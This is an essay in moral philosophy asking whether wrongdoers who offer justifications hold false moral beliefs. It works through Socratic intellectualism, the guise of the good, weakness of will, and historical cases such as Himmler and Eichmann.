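# Are wrongdoers who justify themselves confused about morality?

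## Reasons, justifications and moral beliefs

People who do serious wrong usually offer reasons for it. An embezzler points to years of low pay, an official to his orders, a soldier to what the enemy did first. Some of these people seem to believe they acted rightly, while others give reasons they would never accept from anyone else. Philosophers, criminologists and psychologists disagree about what the reasons show. One answer is that the wrongdoer holds a false belief about morality. Another is that he accepts the same morality as his victims but has persuaded himself that it doesn't apply in this case. A third is that he has no moral view of what he did. The same question now arises about AI systems that write out reasons for what they do.

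A justification, as used here, is a consideration that an agent offers, to others or to himself, to show that an action was acceptable. The consideration need not be true, and the agent need not believe it or have acted on it. A justification alone therefore cannot show whether a wrongdoer is confused about morality. It may be exactly what moved him to act, or he may have thought of it the next morning or picked it because a judge was likely to accept it.

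### Three kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister deciding whether to tax sugary drinks. If the tax would reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason to introduce it.

A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, whether or not it favours the action. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The company's profits are her motivating reason, but they don't count in favour of the tax.

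Some explanations of behaviour cite neither. If a man snaps at a friend because he has slept badly, his lack of sleep is a merely explanatory reason. It explains the remark, but he did not weigh it and decide that it was a reason to be rude.

Motivating reasons can be false. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, which he believes but which is false. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a falsehood a reason or only an "apparent" reason. It counts as a motivating reason here because the wrongdoer acted on it.

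It can also be hard for an observer to tell which reason a person acted on. Suppose a man vacuums the house early in the morning. He believes that he will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. He sees both as reasons to vacuum now, but he might act on only one. If he acts out of spite and then tells the neighbour about his busy afternoon, he cites a real reason that he believed at the time, but he still misreports why he did it. This possibility was central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons people act on cause their actions. If Davidson was right, we cannot tell from the quality of a justification whether anyone acted on it.

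### A good reason and a right action

"I had a good reason" and "it was morally right" are different claims, and a person can make either one without the other.

Most reasons are pro tanto, meaning that they count in favour of an action but other considerations may outweigh them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009), the pleasure of a cigarette is a good reason to smoke it, even for someone who thinks that on balance he shouldn't. Similarly, a thief who claims he had a good reason to steal may well be correct, since money is useful, and he can still admit that the theft was wrong. In a looser sense, a person can also have a good reason because of what he believes, even if the belief is false. Someone who drinks petrol thinking it is water has a reason to drink it in this sense only.

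The same entry gives a hypothetical example of the reverse case. Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest only to impress Guinevere, but she is not impressed, and marrying her would make him miserable. If he learned this, he could truthfully say that the campaign was right but that his reason for joining it was worthless.

Some philosophers go further and allow that an action can be morally required of a person who has no decisive reason to do it. Philippa Foot seems to have held that any reason to act morally must come from a commitment or an interest, which a given person might lack. Bernard Gert held that moral behaviour is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required. Most defenders of a universal morality resist such views, because they allow a rational person who is told that an act is required to ask "So what?" The two claims are separate whichever side is right.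 Even if there is always a reason to act morally, people can do the right thing without acting on that reason, as Lancelot does.

### What a moral belief adds

A moral belief is a belief that an action, or a kind of action, is morally right, permissible or wrong. It is hard to say what separates such a belief from one about law, manners or self-interest. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, lists as an open question what, if anything, unites people's judgments of moral wrongness. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, warns that the meaning of "morality" varies enough to undermine arguments that take one definition for granted. Still, two features distinguish moral beliefs from these other kinds well enough.

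One feature of a moral belief is that it applies to anyone in the same position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, a person's own morality cannot be a guide that she would prefer others not to follow. She need not demand of everyone what she demands of herself, though. A woman who gives away half her income may think no less of neighbours who keep theirs, but she would be willing for them to do as she does. "It's all right when I do it" is not a moral belief unless the speaker can name something about her position that would make it all right for others too.

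Moral beliefs also support guilt and blame. On Allan Gibbard's account, to judge an act wrong is to accept norms under which guilt at doing it, and anger at others who do it, are appropriate. John Skorupski, following John Stuart Mill, ties wrongness to punishment and blame instead. But as Skorupski stresses, we may need moral concepts to understand guilt and blame, which would make a definition of wrongness in terms of them circular. This is a serious problem for a definition, but a small one if we use guilt and blame only as signs that someone holds a moral belief. Even if we need the concept of wrongness to understand these reactions, someone who would feel no guilt at doing a thing, and no anger at anyone else who did it, probably does not believe that it is wrong.

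The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes accepting a moral code from advocating it. Accepting a code may include intending to live by it and feeling guilty when one fails to. Hypocrites can advocate a code because advocacy requires neither. Justifying oneself to others is close to advocacy, so a person can appeal to a code that he does not accept.

Calling a moral belief false assumes a standard that it fails to meet. Ethical relativists deny that any universal standard exists, and hold that the only moralities are those of actual societies and individuals. For them, a wrongdoer can go against his society's code or his own, but not against a universal morality. The discussion of false moral beliefs below assumes that a universal standard does exist. This assumption is fairly safe, since philosophers who believe in a universal morality agree that it prohibits killing, causing pain and deceiving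 without strong justification.

Being confused about morality means holding a false moral belief or misapplying a true one. Being mistaken about a non-moral fact doesn't count, and neither does knowing that an act is wrong but not caring.

The form of a person's defence gives a first clue to which of these he is. J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), separated justifying an act from excusing it. To justify an act is to admit doing it and argue that it was good, or at least permissible. To excuse it is to admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility. If you dropped the tea-tray because an emotional storm was about to break out, you have a justification, and if you dropped it because of a wasp, you have an excuse. Austin's description of justification leaves room for two different positions. The speaker may challenge the rule by holding that such acts are acceptable in general,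 or may accept the rule and ask for an exemption because of the special circumstances. Austin also thought that justifications and excuses blur in practice. "He provoked me" can mean that the speaker lost control or was entitled to hit back, and the speaker may not have decided which.

### The bookkeeper

Imagine a bookkeeper who moves $5,000 from her firm's account into her own. Months later an auditor finds the transfer and asks her about it. She answers, "The firm owes me at least that much." Here are five things she might have had in mind.

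(a) She wrongly thinks that the firm owed her the money. She remembers being promised a bonus, and believes that it never arrived and that her job allows her to pay it out. In fact the bonus came with her March salary. She is confused about her pay, not about morality, because she agrees that nobody may take other people's money and thinks that this money was hers.

English law draws the same line. Under Section 2 of the Theft Act 1968, taking property is not dishonest if the taker believes that he has a legal right to it. In *R v Robinson*, as summarised by judy.legal, a woman owed Robinson £7. He went to her husband brandishing a knife, picked up a £5 note that the husband dropped in the fight, and demanded the other £2. Robbery requires theft and theft requires dishonesty, so a belief that he had a legal right to the money would defeat the charge, even though he had brandished a knife.

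Whether the bookkeeper's defence is a justification or an excuse is less clear. Baron (2004), in *Justifications and Excuses*, asks which of the two someone has when they act on a reasonable but mistaken belief. She traces part of the disagreement to whether "justified" primarily describes the agent or the action, and she favours the agent. On either reading, the bookkeeper's moral beliefs are not mistaken, but only if "owed" refers to something like a contract. If she means that a fair employer would have paid her more, no payslip could prove her wrong, and her case becomes the same as the next one.

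(b) She believes that taking from employers who underpay is right. Suppose the firm does underpay, so she has the facts right. She would approve of a bookkeeper across the street who did the same, and she feels no guilt, so her belief has both marks of a moral belief. If it is false, she is confused about morality. (A reader who thinks it is true can substitute a worse principle.) Harman's *Ethics Is Hard* describes such people, who are trying to act as they should but are wrong about how they should act.

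The English test for dishonesty does not help her. Monaghan (2022) explains in *Criminal Law Directions* that a court considers what the defendant knew or honestly believed about the facts, then asks whether ordinary decent people would find the conduct dishonest. The court would take into account what she believed about her pay, but it would not judge her conduct by her own view of what underpaid workers may do.

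Ordinary judgment seems to draw the same distinction in many places, though not everywhere. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, asked people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones about harmful acts done under various circumstances. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that all the societies harshly judged both a blow struck on purpose and one struck from a differing moral belief. All but the Yasawa of Fiji judged a blow struck under a mistake of fact less severely than either. The cases concerned physical harm, so the result may not fully apply to money, but it does suggest that philosophers and lawyers are not the only people who distinguish (a) from (b).

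(c) She accepts that theft is wrong but calls this a loan, because she means to pay the money back by Christmas. But a loan needs a lender who agrees to it, and she knows that nobody at the firm agreed. She has a true moral belief and all the relevant facts, but she fails to apply the belief to the facts. If she sincerely thinks of the transfer as a loan, she is confused about morality, though about its application rather than its content. If she calls it a loan only for show, she is not confused. Criminologists call this kind of justification a neutralization, because it lets a person break a norm that she still accepts by treating her own case as an exception.

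(d) She knows that people call it wrong and does not care. She is not confused, since she could predict the auditor's verdict. Philosophers dispute whether she believes the act is wrong or only knows that others do. If everyone has good reason to do what morality requires, she is overlooking a reason, but that would be a mistake about what she has reason to do, not about which acts are wrong.

(e) She judges the theft wrong and cares that it is, but gives in. Her rent was overdue, the transfer took two minutes, and she has been ashamed of it since. She isn't confused about anything either. Her case fits the old thesis that people always see some good in what they intentionally do. She saw some good in paying the rent, but she never thought this made the theft right.

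Her answer to the auditor fits every version. In (a) she is reporting what she believes about the payroll, and in (b) she is stating a principle in shorthand. In (c), where she calls the money a loan, she means that the firm could hardly object to lending it. In (d) she has guessed that auditors go easier on the underpaid, and in (e) she is embarrassed and gives the least bad answer she can think of.

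More questions would separate some of the versions. If she were shown the March payslip, she would probably be appalled and offer the money back in (a), but it would change nothing in (b). If she were asked about a clerk who did the same thing last year, she would probably approve in (b) and condemn the clerk as she condemns herself in (e), while in (c) she may well find that the clerk's "loan" looks a lot like theft. Concealment counts against (a), but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a woman who thinks she is in the right can still be afraid of the police. In (d), the bookkeeper knows what people expect to hear and can give whichever answers suit her.

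The bookkeeper may not know the answer herself. The 2009 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the philosopher Michael Smith's example of a vain man who chooses a shop because it has a mirror, though he is never aware that this is his reason. If someone asked him why he went there, he would probably mention the prices, and he would not be lying.

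## The view that every wrongdoer is mistaken about what is good

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates holds that anyone who knows what is good will do it, so bad actions always come from ignorance. Philosophers call this view Socratic intellectualism. If it is true, the bookkeeper who stole while judging the theft wrong cannot have fully known what she was doing, and every other wrongdoer is mistaken too, whatever defence he offers.

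### Socrates' argument

In Plato's *Meno* (1924, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), the young aristocrat Meno proposes that virtue is the desire for honourable things combined with the power to get them. Socrates answers that the desire can't be what makes one man better than another, because everybody wants good things. Meno objects that some people want bad things, and that some of them know the things are bad. Socrates then gets him to agree to these steps:

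1. A person who wants a bad thing because he takes it to be good is really after something good.
2. A person who wants a bad thing and knows that it is bad also knows that it will harm him if he gets it.
3. Harm makes people miserable, in proportion to how much of it they suffer.
4. Nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody wants a bad thing while knowing that it is bad.

"Bad" in the second step has to mean bad for the person who gets the thing. A man can know that his rich uncle's death would be bad for the uncle and still look forward to the inheritance. Scholars also dispute what "everyone desires the good" means. *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6* (2006) describes a "subjectivist" interpretation, on which people desire things under the impression that they are good. If so, anyone who wants a bad thing mistakenly believes it is good.

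This argument is about what people want, but a person might want what is best for him and still do something else in a weak moment. Socrates discusses this possibility in Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, also in Lamb's translation). He says most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave that passion, pleasure or fear can drag about. They say a man may know he shouldn't drink so much and do it anyway because pleasure overcomes him.

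Socrates asks these people what makes such pleasures bad. They can point only to the illness and poverty that come later, which are painful. They also call surgery and military training good, although both hurt, and can point only to later benefits such as health and wealth, which they value for bringing pleasure or removing pain. So by "good" they must mean pleasure and by "bad" pain, counted over the long run.

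Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "the good". "He did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "He did what he knew was bad because the good overcame him", which sounds ridiculous. Socrates can make sense of it only as saying that the man accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. Suppose that an evening's drinking brings 3 units of pleasure and the hangover brings 10 units of pain. Socrates thinks that nobody would accept this trade if he saw the sizes correctly, so the drinker must have misjudged them. Pleasures and pains, like physical objects, look bigger when they are near. At nine in the evening, the hangover looks like only 2 units of pain. Socrates concludes that people need an art of measurement that corrects for distance, and that what they call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

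One weakness of this argument is that it assumes hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. Socrates may not accept hedonism, since Wilburn reads the argument as ad hominem and attributes the hedonism to ordinary people and to the sophist Protagoras. But the assumption may not matter much, because the swap would work with any single scale on which people compared all their options.

The other weakness is harder to fix. The trade is absurd only if people always want things in proportion to how good they judge them to be. Anyone who believes in weakness of will denies this. They think a man can correctly calculate that another drink has a net value of minus 7 and still drink it.

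### The premise that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer

Both arguments concern what is good or bad for the agent himself. The drinker's mistake is about his own health and money. Shortly after the argument in the *Meno*, Meno says that the goods he has in mind include health, wealth, gold and public office. He then agrees that getting gold unjustly would be vice. So a thief who gets away with stealing gold has obtained something Meno counts as good, and the argument so far doesn't show that the thief made a mistake.

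To show that every wrongdoer is mistaken about what is good, Socrates needs a further premise, that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer more than it benefits him. He argues for this in Plato's *Gorgias*. His opponent Polus cites Archelaus, who gained the throne of Macedon by murder, as both unjust and happy. But Polus also grants that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Socrates replies that one thing can be more shameful than another only by being more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong isn't more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful. The argument is weak because the harm that makes an act shameful might fall on the victims or the city rather than on the wrongdoer.

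Even if the premise is true and Archelaus was terribly mistaken about his own happiness, he may still have known that the murders were unjust, as Polus does while admiring him. His belief that injustice would make him happy was false, but it was not a moral belief. So even with its extra premise, the Socratic argument shows only that wrongdoers are confused about their own interests.

### The guise of the good

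Many later philosophers have defended a weaker claim, that a person sees whatever he intentionally does as good in some respect. This is known as the guise of the good thesis, which Kant already knew as an "old formula of the schools". The good that the person sees need not be real, or the greatest good available.

The best support for the thesis comes from how we explain actions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it, and that we keep asking until the answer shows what is desirable about the action. Tenenbaum's handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good* gives the example of someone pumping water. If she says she wants the water to go a mile further south, we still want to know why, but we stop asking if she says it will reach children who have no clean water. In Anscombe's own example, a man hunts out all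 the green books in his house and spreads them on the roof, and we don't understand him if he says he just thought he would.

In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) argues that people who act intentionally believe their action has some feature that makes it worth doing, and act because of this belief. They may be unable to put the feature into words, and they may be wrong about it. But if we cannot find any such belief, we have not found the person's reason for acting.

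Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, adds that the action has to make sense to the person doing it, not only to onlookers. He describes a man called Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming and thought that he should kneel in front of it. He knelt, and the car stopped just short of him. Dave couldn't explain why he had done it when the driver demanded a reason, and he still couldn't some 25 years later. Since Dave did think that he should kneel, Boswell concludes that merely thinking "I should" is not enough to make sense of an action, and that the agent must see some specific kind of good in it.

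This point helps answer an objection from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. He argues that drinking coffee because one loves Sophocles makes no sense, even if the drinker considers this a good reason. Boswell agrees, but if the drinker thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we can understand her aim, however odd her idea of honour. So the thesis is most plausible when the good in question is something particular, such as honour, safety or a pleasant taste.

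### Perverse, depressed and frightened people

Critics have looked for people who act without seeing any good in what they do. Michael Stocker and David Velleman pointed to perverse agents, who do things because they are bad. Augustine wrote that he once stole a pear with no motive except wickedness, and Milton's Satan makes evil his good. Anscombe replied that even Satan sees a good in this, the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman found this unconvincing because it still makes Satan a lover of the good, "a rather sappy Satan", as quoted in Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good*.

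Tenenbaum has a better reply. If badness as such attracted Satan, he ought to like foul-tasting food and badly played music, and he doesn't seem to. What attracts him is moral badness, in which he can see some other kind of good. This seems right, but it counts against using the thesis to show that wrongdoers have false moral beliefs. Someone who is attracted to an act because it is morally wrong can hardly be acting on the belief that it is morally right.

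This reply may not cover one sort of perversity. Raz imagines a "Luciferian" agent who knows that badness is no reason to do anything but tries to make it his reason, in order to defy the limits of what can be thought. Raz concludes that the agent either acts on an irrational belief that badness has become a reason, or deceives himself into thinking that he does. If the first description is correct, the thesis has an exception, but a very small one, because few wrongdoers have this aim.

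Stocker's other cases involve depression. A depressed woman may judge that it would be good to see her friends or finish her work, and have no desire to do either. As Tenenbaum (2013) explains in *Guise of the Good*, this counts against the claim that whatever we judge to be good motivates us, which is different from the claim that we see good in whatever we pursue. Some philosophers accept both claims, but the case is no objection to someone who accepts only the second, because the woman pursues nothing. It is a bigger problem for Socrates, who thinks that knowing what is good is enough to make a person do it.

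Setiya's main argument is more general. He says that to act for a reason, a person needs to know what explains his action, and an explanation need not be a justification. Suppose a father runs out of a burning house and leaves his family inside. He can consistently say that the danger is his reason for fleeing and that it does not justify fleeing at all. So he can act for a reason without thinking it is a good one.

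Tenenbaum answers by comparing the father's thought with "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" (Moore's paradox). Both halves can be true together, but nobody can sensibly believe both. Similarly, other people may be right that a man acted for a worthless reason, although he could not have acted for it while thinking it worthless. This reply shows a gap in Setiya's argument, but Setiya may still be able to fill it. The father is a poor example, though, because he presumably sees something good in staying alive and means that this doesn't entitle him to abandon his family. If so, he acts under the guise of the good while believing that he is doing wrong.

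Bernard Williams questioned whether people acting in ordinary ways always think that what they want is good. As Orsi reconstructs the argument in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, thinking something good is an "extra step" beyond wanting it. To call a thing good in the ordinary sense is to suggest that other people could recognise it as good, and we want many things without supposing that. "Good for me" suggests a view of one's longer-term interests, which a sudden want may not involve. A defender can reply that the object of a desire only has to seem good, which requires no judgment. Orsi thinks replies of this kind fail. Even if they succeed, they make the thesis easier to accept by making it less informative about what anyone believes.

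### Weakness of will

A weak-willed (akratic) person does what he himself judges to be worse. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates' denial that this happens plainly conflicts with how things appear, but his own account concedes a good deal to Socrates. The akratic person has the relevant knowledge but can't use it while under the influence of appetite, much as a drunk man can recite verses without understanding them. Aristotle contrasts him with the self-indulgent person, who pursues every pleasure because he thinks he ought to. Unlike the akratic person, the self-indulgent person doesn't regret what he did. If Aristotle is right, only the self-indulgent person has false principles, but an observer who sees both men overeat can't tell which of them that is.

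Donald Davidson tried to explain how someone could knowingly act against his better judgment. He found it plausible that a person who judges one option better than another will want it more, which seems to rule out weakness of will. His solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgment. Suppose a student watches a whole season of her favourite series when she has an exam to prepare for. She judges that, given all the relevant considerations, it is best to study. She also judges, without qualification, that it is best to watch. These judgments don't contradict each other, because only the first is relative to a body of considerations. But it is irrational to hold both, and Davidson thought this is what is wrong with weak-willed people.

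Critics object that weak-willed people often act against their unqualified judgment as well. The student may think that watching is the worse thing to do, and still press play. Tenenbaum suggests that defenders of the guise of the good can accept this, because desires are like visual appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them, and an action can likewise look good to someone who knows that it isn't. In an example he takes from Gary Watson, a losing squash player wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, though he sees no value in doing so. If the player gives in, he treats the appearance as if it were correct, as a person might trust his eyes over his ruler.

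Tenenbaum avoids the objection to Davidson, but a drawback of his view is that a person can act under the guise of the good without believing that the action is good.

The apostle Paul describes the same experience in his letter to the Romans, where he says that he does the very thing he hates. *How Sinful Is Sin?* (Taliaferro and Knuths, 2023), which defends the guise of the good, suggests that he may be describing something like addiction, in which a person has lost control of himself. That explanation may fit an alcoholic, but it is less convincing for someone who calmly puts off visiting a sick friend for the fourth week running and is ashamed each time.

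### From "some good" to "morally right"

Even if the guise of the good is true, a thief who saw some good in stealing need not have believed that the theft was right. Taliaferro and Knuths come close to inferring that he must have when they write that they can hardly understand how anyone could do a thing without approving of it at the time. They suggest that a purse-snatcher must tell himself that the woman doesn't need all that money, or that he has a family to feed, or that he deserves a fortune because of past harms.

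He might tell himself any of these things, but he doesn't have to. He might think only that the purse has enough money in it to buy him a good dinner. This answers the question "Why?" as well as the children's drinking water did, and it involves no view about whether he may take the purse. If asked, he could say that of course it was wrong.

Defenders of the thesis mostly agree that "good" covers more than moral good. Raz says he gives the word a wider meaning than it has in English, to include what is attractive or enjoyable as well as what is moral. Boswell warns readers not to take it to mean moral value. Tenenbaum points out that even an amoralist, who understands moral claims but is not moved by them, is not a counterexample to the thesis, because he can pursue what he considers good in other ways.

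Even a wrongdoer who thinks that his act is good overall, and not merely in some respect, may mean that it is good overall for him. Archelaus could have weighed the throne against the risk of assassination and decided that the murders were well worth it, without ever supposing that they were just.

Some wrongdoers believe they are in the right, but that belief may not be what moved them. Raz describes a man whose desire for revenge leads him to believe that someone who injured him by accident did it on purpose. The man thinks he is retaliating for a deliberate injury, but his desire for revenge produced both the belief and the retaliation. His false belief is also about what happened, so his principle that one may retaliate for deliberate injuries could still be sound.

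To get from the guise of the good to a conclusion about moral beliefs, a follower of Socrates would need two more premises:

- Anyone who judges an act to be morally wrong also judges it to be the worse option overall.
- Nobody intentionally takes an option while judging it to be the worse one overall.

Together these premises entail that nobody intentionally does what he judges at the time to be wrong. But weakness of will is a strong reason to doubt the second premise, and anyone who thinks as Polus does about Archelaus is a counterexample to the first. Even if both were true, they would show only that the wrongdoer lacked the belief that his act was wrong. He might have had no opinion on the matter, rather than a false belief that it was right.

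Socrates could defend the first premise by saying that Polus doesn't really know what injustice is. On this view, a person who fully understood that an act was unjust would see that it would ruin him, so anyone who thinks that injustice can pay has only picked up the word from other people. Every wrongdoer would then be confused about morality, but so would many honest people. A shopkeeper who has never cheated a customer but believes that some cheats live long and happy lives would be as confused as the cheats.

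## The view that many wrongdoers sincerely hold false moral beliefs

Someone who rejects Socrates' argument can still think that many wrongdoers, including some of the worst, believe they are doing right, like the bookkeeper who approves of taking money from employers who underpay. Inquisitors, segregationists and participants in genocide, for example, often defended what they did, sometimes in private or among people who already agreed with them.

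### The case against conscious wickedness

LaFollette, in *The Greatest Vice?*, argues that we are too quick to blame serious wrongdoing on bad character. We tend to suppose that the wrongdoer is insane, doesn't care about morality, knows he is doing wrong, or has deliberately put himself first. LaFollette thinks each of these is true of some people, but of far fewer than we suppose.

Insanity can't explain a genocide in which large numbers of ordinary people took part. Indifference to morality is rarer than it looks. People who claim not to care about right and wrong usually complain of being wronged when someone hurts them, and they also defend themselves when criticised. Some only want to avoid blame, but many appear to mean what they say.

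Conscious wickedness is no better an explanation of organised cruelty. Over several hundred years, church officials tortured or killed thousands of alleged heretics. The Church saw the torture as a way of purifying the soul, and so did some of its victims. Most white Southerners in the United States thought that racial discrimination was at least permissible, and LaFollette admits that he did too when he was growing up. Pol Pot, who was largely responsible for the deaths of a million Cambodians, told an interviewer about twenty years later that he had made mistakes but his conscience was clear.

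Some of these examples are better evidence than others. A man whom most of the world blames for a million deaths has a strong motive to say that his conscience is clear. LaFollette's admission is better evidence because it embarrasses him. But he is describing himself as a boy who grew up with segregation, and an official who enforced it may have known more about it and been less convinced that it was right.

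LaFollette also notices that wrongdoers rarely offer bizarre or repugnant defences. Nobody justifies cheating a friend by pointing out that squares have four sides. Wrongdoers give reasons that their society already accepts, such as removing a threat or giving others what they deserve. Sincere wrongdoers would do this because they learnt their morality from that society, but liars would do it too, because they want people to believe them.

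LaFollette's own explanation is that most wrongdoers have failed to examine themselves. They don't know the relevant history, they overlook what is in front of them, and they have biases they can't detect by looking inward. He cites research in which people's ratings of their own intelligence correlated only weakly with their test scores (between .2 and .3), and a finding that 94% of professors consider themselves above average. These results concern talent rather than morality, but they make it easier to believe that a cruel official could sincerely think himself fair.

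### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and Jonathan Edwards

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes three people who sincerely lived, or seem to have lived, by a false morality. He calls this a "bad morality", meaning one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, though he doesn't claim to be able to prove that his own are better. A person has a bad morality if he sincerely assents to such principles and tries to live up to them, which can be as hard as living up to good ones.

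Sympathy often makes it hard for people to act on their moral principles. By sympathy, Bennett means feelings such as pity or reluctance to cause someone pain, which he insists are not moral judgments. A mother may feel for her screaming child and still think she ought to hand him over to the doctor. We side with her principles in this case, but we may side with the feelings when someone's principles are bad.

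In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping Jim escape from Miss Watson, who owns him under the law of the time. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He thinks that Miss Watson never did him any harm and that he is helping her property run away. Jim says that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, which shocks Huck even more. Huck sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says he is white.

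Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck never thinks that friendship matters more than property, or that nobody can own a human being. He can't bring himself to do what he thinks is right, and he despises himself for it. Afterwards he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and to do whatever is handiest.

Bennett thinks Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, felt the same kind of conflict but acted on his principles. Himmler praised his men for killing Jews while remaining "decent fellows", and wanted them to become neither heartless ruffians nor nervous wrecks. His physician, Kersten, attributed his nausea and stomach convulsions to a division in his mind, and Bennett agrees. This part of the case is weak because stomach trouble has many causes, and Kersten is the only source for a conversation in which Himmler called the killing a great burden.

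Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian, seems to have felt no conflict. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, that God is infinitely excellent, and that any crime against God is therefore infinitely bad and deserves eternal torment. He added that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they hear the damned shrieking. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tortured nobody.

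Bennett advises us to test our principles against our sympathies, but not to let the sympathies win every time. He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier tempted towards pacifism by its horrors should have kept his sympathies in check.

Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that the philosophers Bennett and Nomy Arpaly draw from it. Even if Clarke is right about Twain, a boy like Bennett's Huck could exist. He feels guilty about helping Jim and thinks that any honest person would turn Jim in. This moral belief is false, but he still does the right thing. So we can't infer how badly people will behave from their false moral beliefs. Because the example is fictional, it also isn't evidence of how many real wrongdoers have such beliefs.

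### Fiske and Rai on violence

In *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and his co-author Tage Rai argue that most violence is morally motivated. According to The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous?* (2015), they include gang violence, war, rape and even football, all of which they think can seem justified or righteous to the people inflicting the harm. On their account, people use violence to make their relationships the way they think they ought to be. For instance, a father might beat his son to restore his authority, or a gang member might shoot a rival to get even.

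The book's cases range from human sacrifice and medieval jousts to torture, suicide terrorism and mass murder. This impressive range suggests that violence with a moral motive occurs almost everywhere, but a collection of cases can't easily show that *most* violence has such a motive. People who sacrifice victims to a god do it in public and explain why, whereas muggers seldom record their reasons. A survey that relies on recorded reasons will therefore overrepresent people who thought they were justified.

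It is also unclear whether some of the motives cited as moral are moral at all. Times Higher Education reported one explanation of why a man might fire a gun during a bank robbery. On this account, he is unlikely to be maximising his profits, because armed robbery is a risky and inefficient way to pay the rent, and is more likely to want standing among his peers or revenge on his rivals. But people often do inefficient things because they are desperate or bad at planning, and wanting to look tough is not a moral belief.

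To judge whether a violent person's motive is moral, it helps to ask whether he would accept the same treatment from others and whether he would feel guilty if he held back. A duellist might pass both tests, since he would be ashamed to refuse a challenge and grants that his opponent has as much right to shoot as he does. A husband who hits his wife for disobeying him may also believe that husbands in general are entitled to do this. The robber probably doesn't think that his own brother may be shot by anyone who needs standing. If his motive still counts as moral, "moral" is being used so broadly that the thesis is little help in deciding whether he is confused about morality.

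Rai makes a better point in an essay quoted in *How Could They?*. Violence often distresses the people who commit it, and they may need training and support to go through with it. Rai argues that this doesn't mean they think deep down that it's wrong. Most of us think it right to jump into icy water to save someone who is drowning, though we wouldn't enjoy it.

### What Himmler's speeches can show

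On 4 October 1943, Himmler spoke to senior SS officers in Posen, in occupied Poland. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, he told them he would speak candidly this once about a very difficult subject that they would never discuss in public. He first used the official word "evacuation", then said outright that he meant the extermination of the Jews. He said most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a thousand corpses lying together, and that they had endured this and remained decent. He called this a page of glory in German history that would never be written. He also claimed that the SS had a moral right to destroy a people that wanted to destroy Germany, but no right to keep even a watch or a cigarette that had belonged to the dead.

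Himmler was not on trial, and many of the men in front of him had organised the killing themselves, so he had nothing to hide from them. His remark about cigarettes also sounds as if he was applying a moral code. But he needed these men to go on killing while Germany was losing ground in the east, and he might have said the same things even if he had private doubts. The speech is excellent evidence of the morality Himmler advocated, but weaker evidence that he accepted it.

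Some readers take Himmler's demand for secrecy as a sign of guilt. He repeated it two days later, when he asked a meeting of party leaders "never to speak about it" (*Himmler Speech*). Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010), in *Distortions of Normativity*, reply that the Nazis knew the rest of the world would condemn the killings but didn't share that judgment. This is plausible, because Himmler complained at Posen that ordinary Germans each knew of one Jew who was an exception, so he evidently expected many of his own countrymen to object. He could have thought the killings were right and still hidden them from people who would disagree.

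The euphemisms are harder to explain. *The Terrible Secret*, a book about how the truth of the genocide was suppressed, notes that the agencies involved used camouflage language even in their internal correspondence, writing that Jews had been "resettled" or "evacuated". Perhaps officials were worried about leaks. But they didn't need to hide the meaning from colleagues who already knew it, so they may also have preferred not to think about the killing.

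Himmler's change of mind is suspicious too. In May 1940 he still wanted to send the Jews to a colony in Africa or elsewhere, and he wrote that he rejected the physical extermination of a people "out of inner conviction" as un-German and impossible. Three years later he called it glorious. Pauer-Studer and Velleman recount that, in between, the regime had run out of places to deport the Jews to. Himmler may have come to believe sincerely that extermination was right, but if so, he seems to have changed his convictions to fit the policy.

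### Eichmann in Jerusalem and in Argentina

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. When Israel tried him in 1961, the philosopher Hannah Arendt concluded that he was a mediocrity rather than a monster, and that he couldn't think from anyone else's standpoint. He complained at length to his interrogator, a German Jew, that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, and seemed to expect sympathy. He said he had followed Kant's moral philosophy, and he could quote the categorical imperative fairly accurately. He was proud that he had made no exceptions for Jews with influential friends. Arendt thought that under the Nazis a man like this could hardly know or feel that he was doing wrong.

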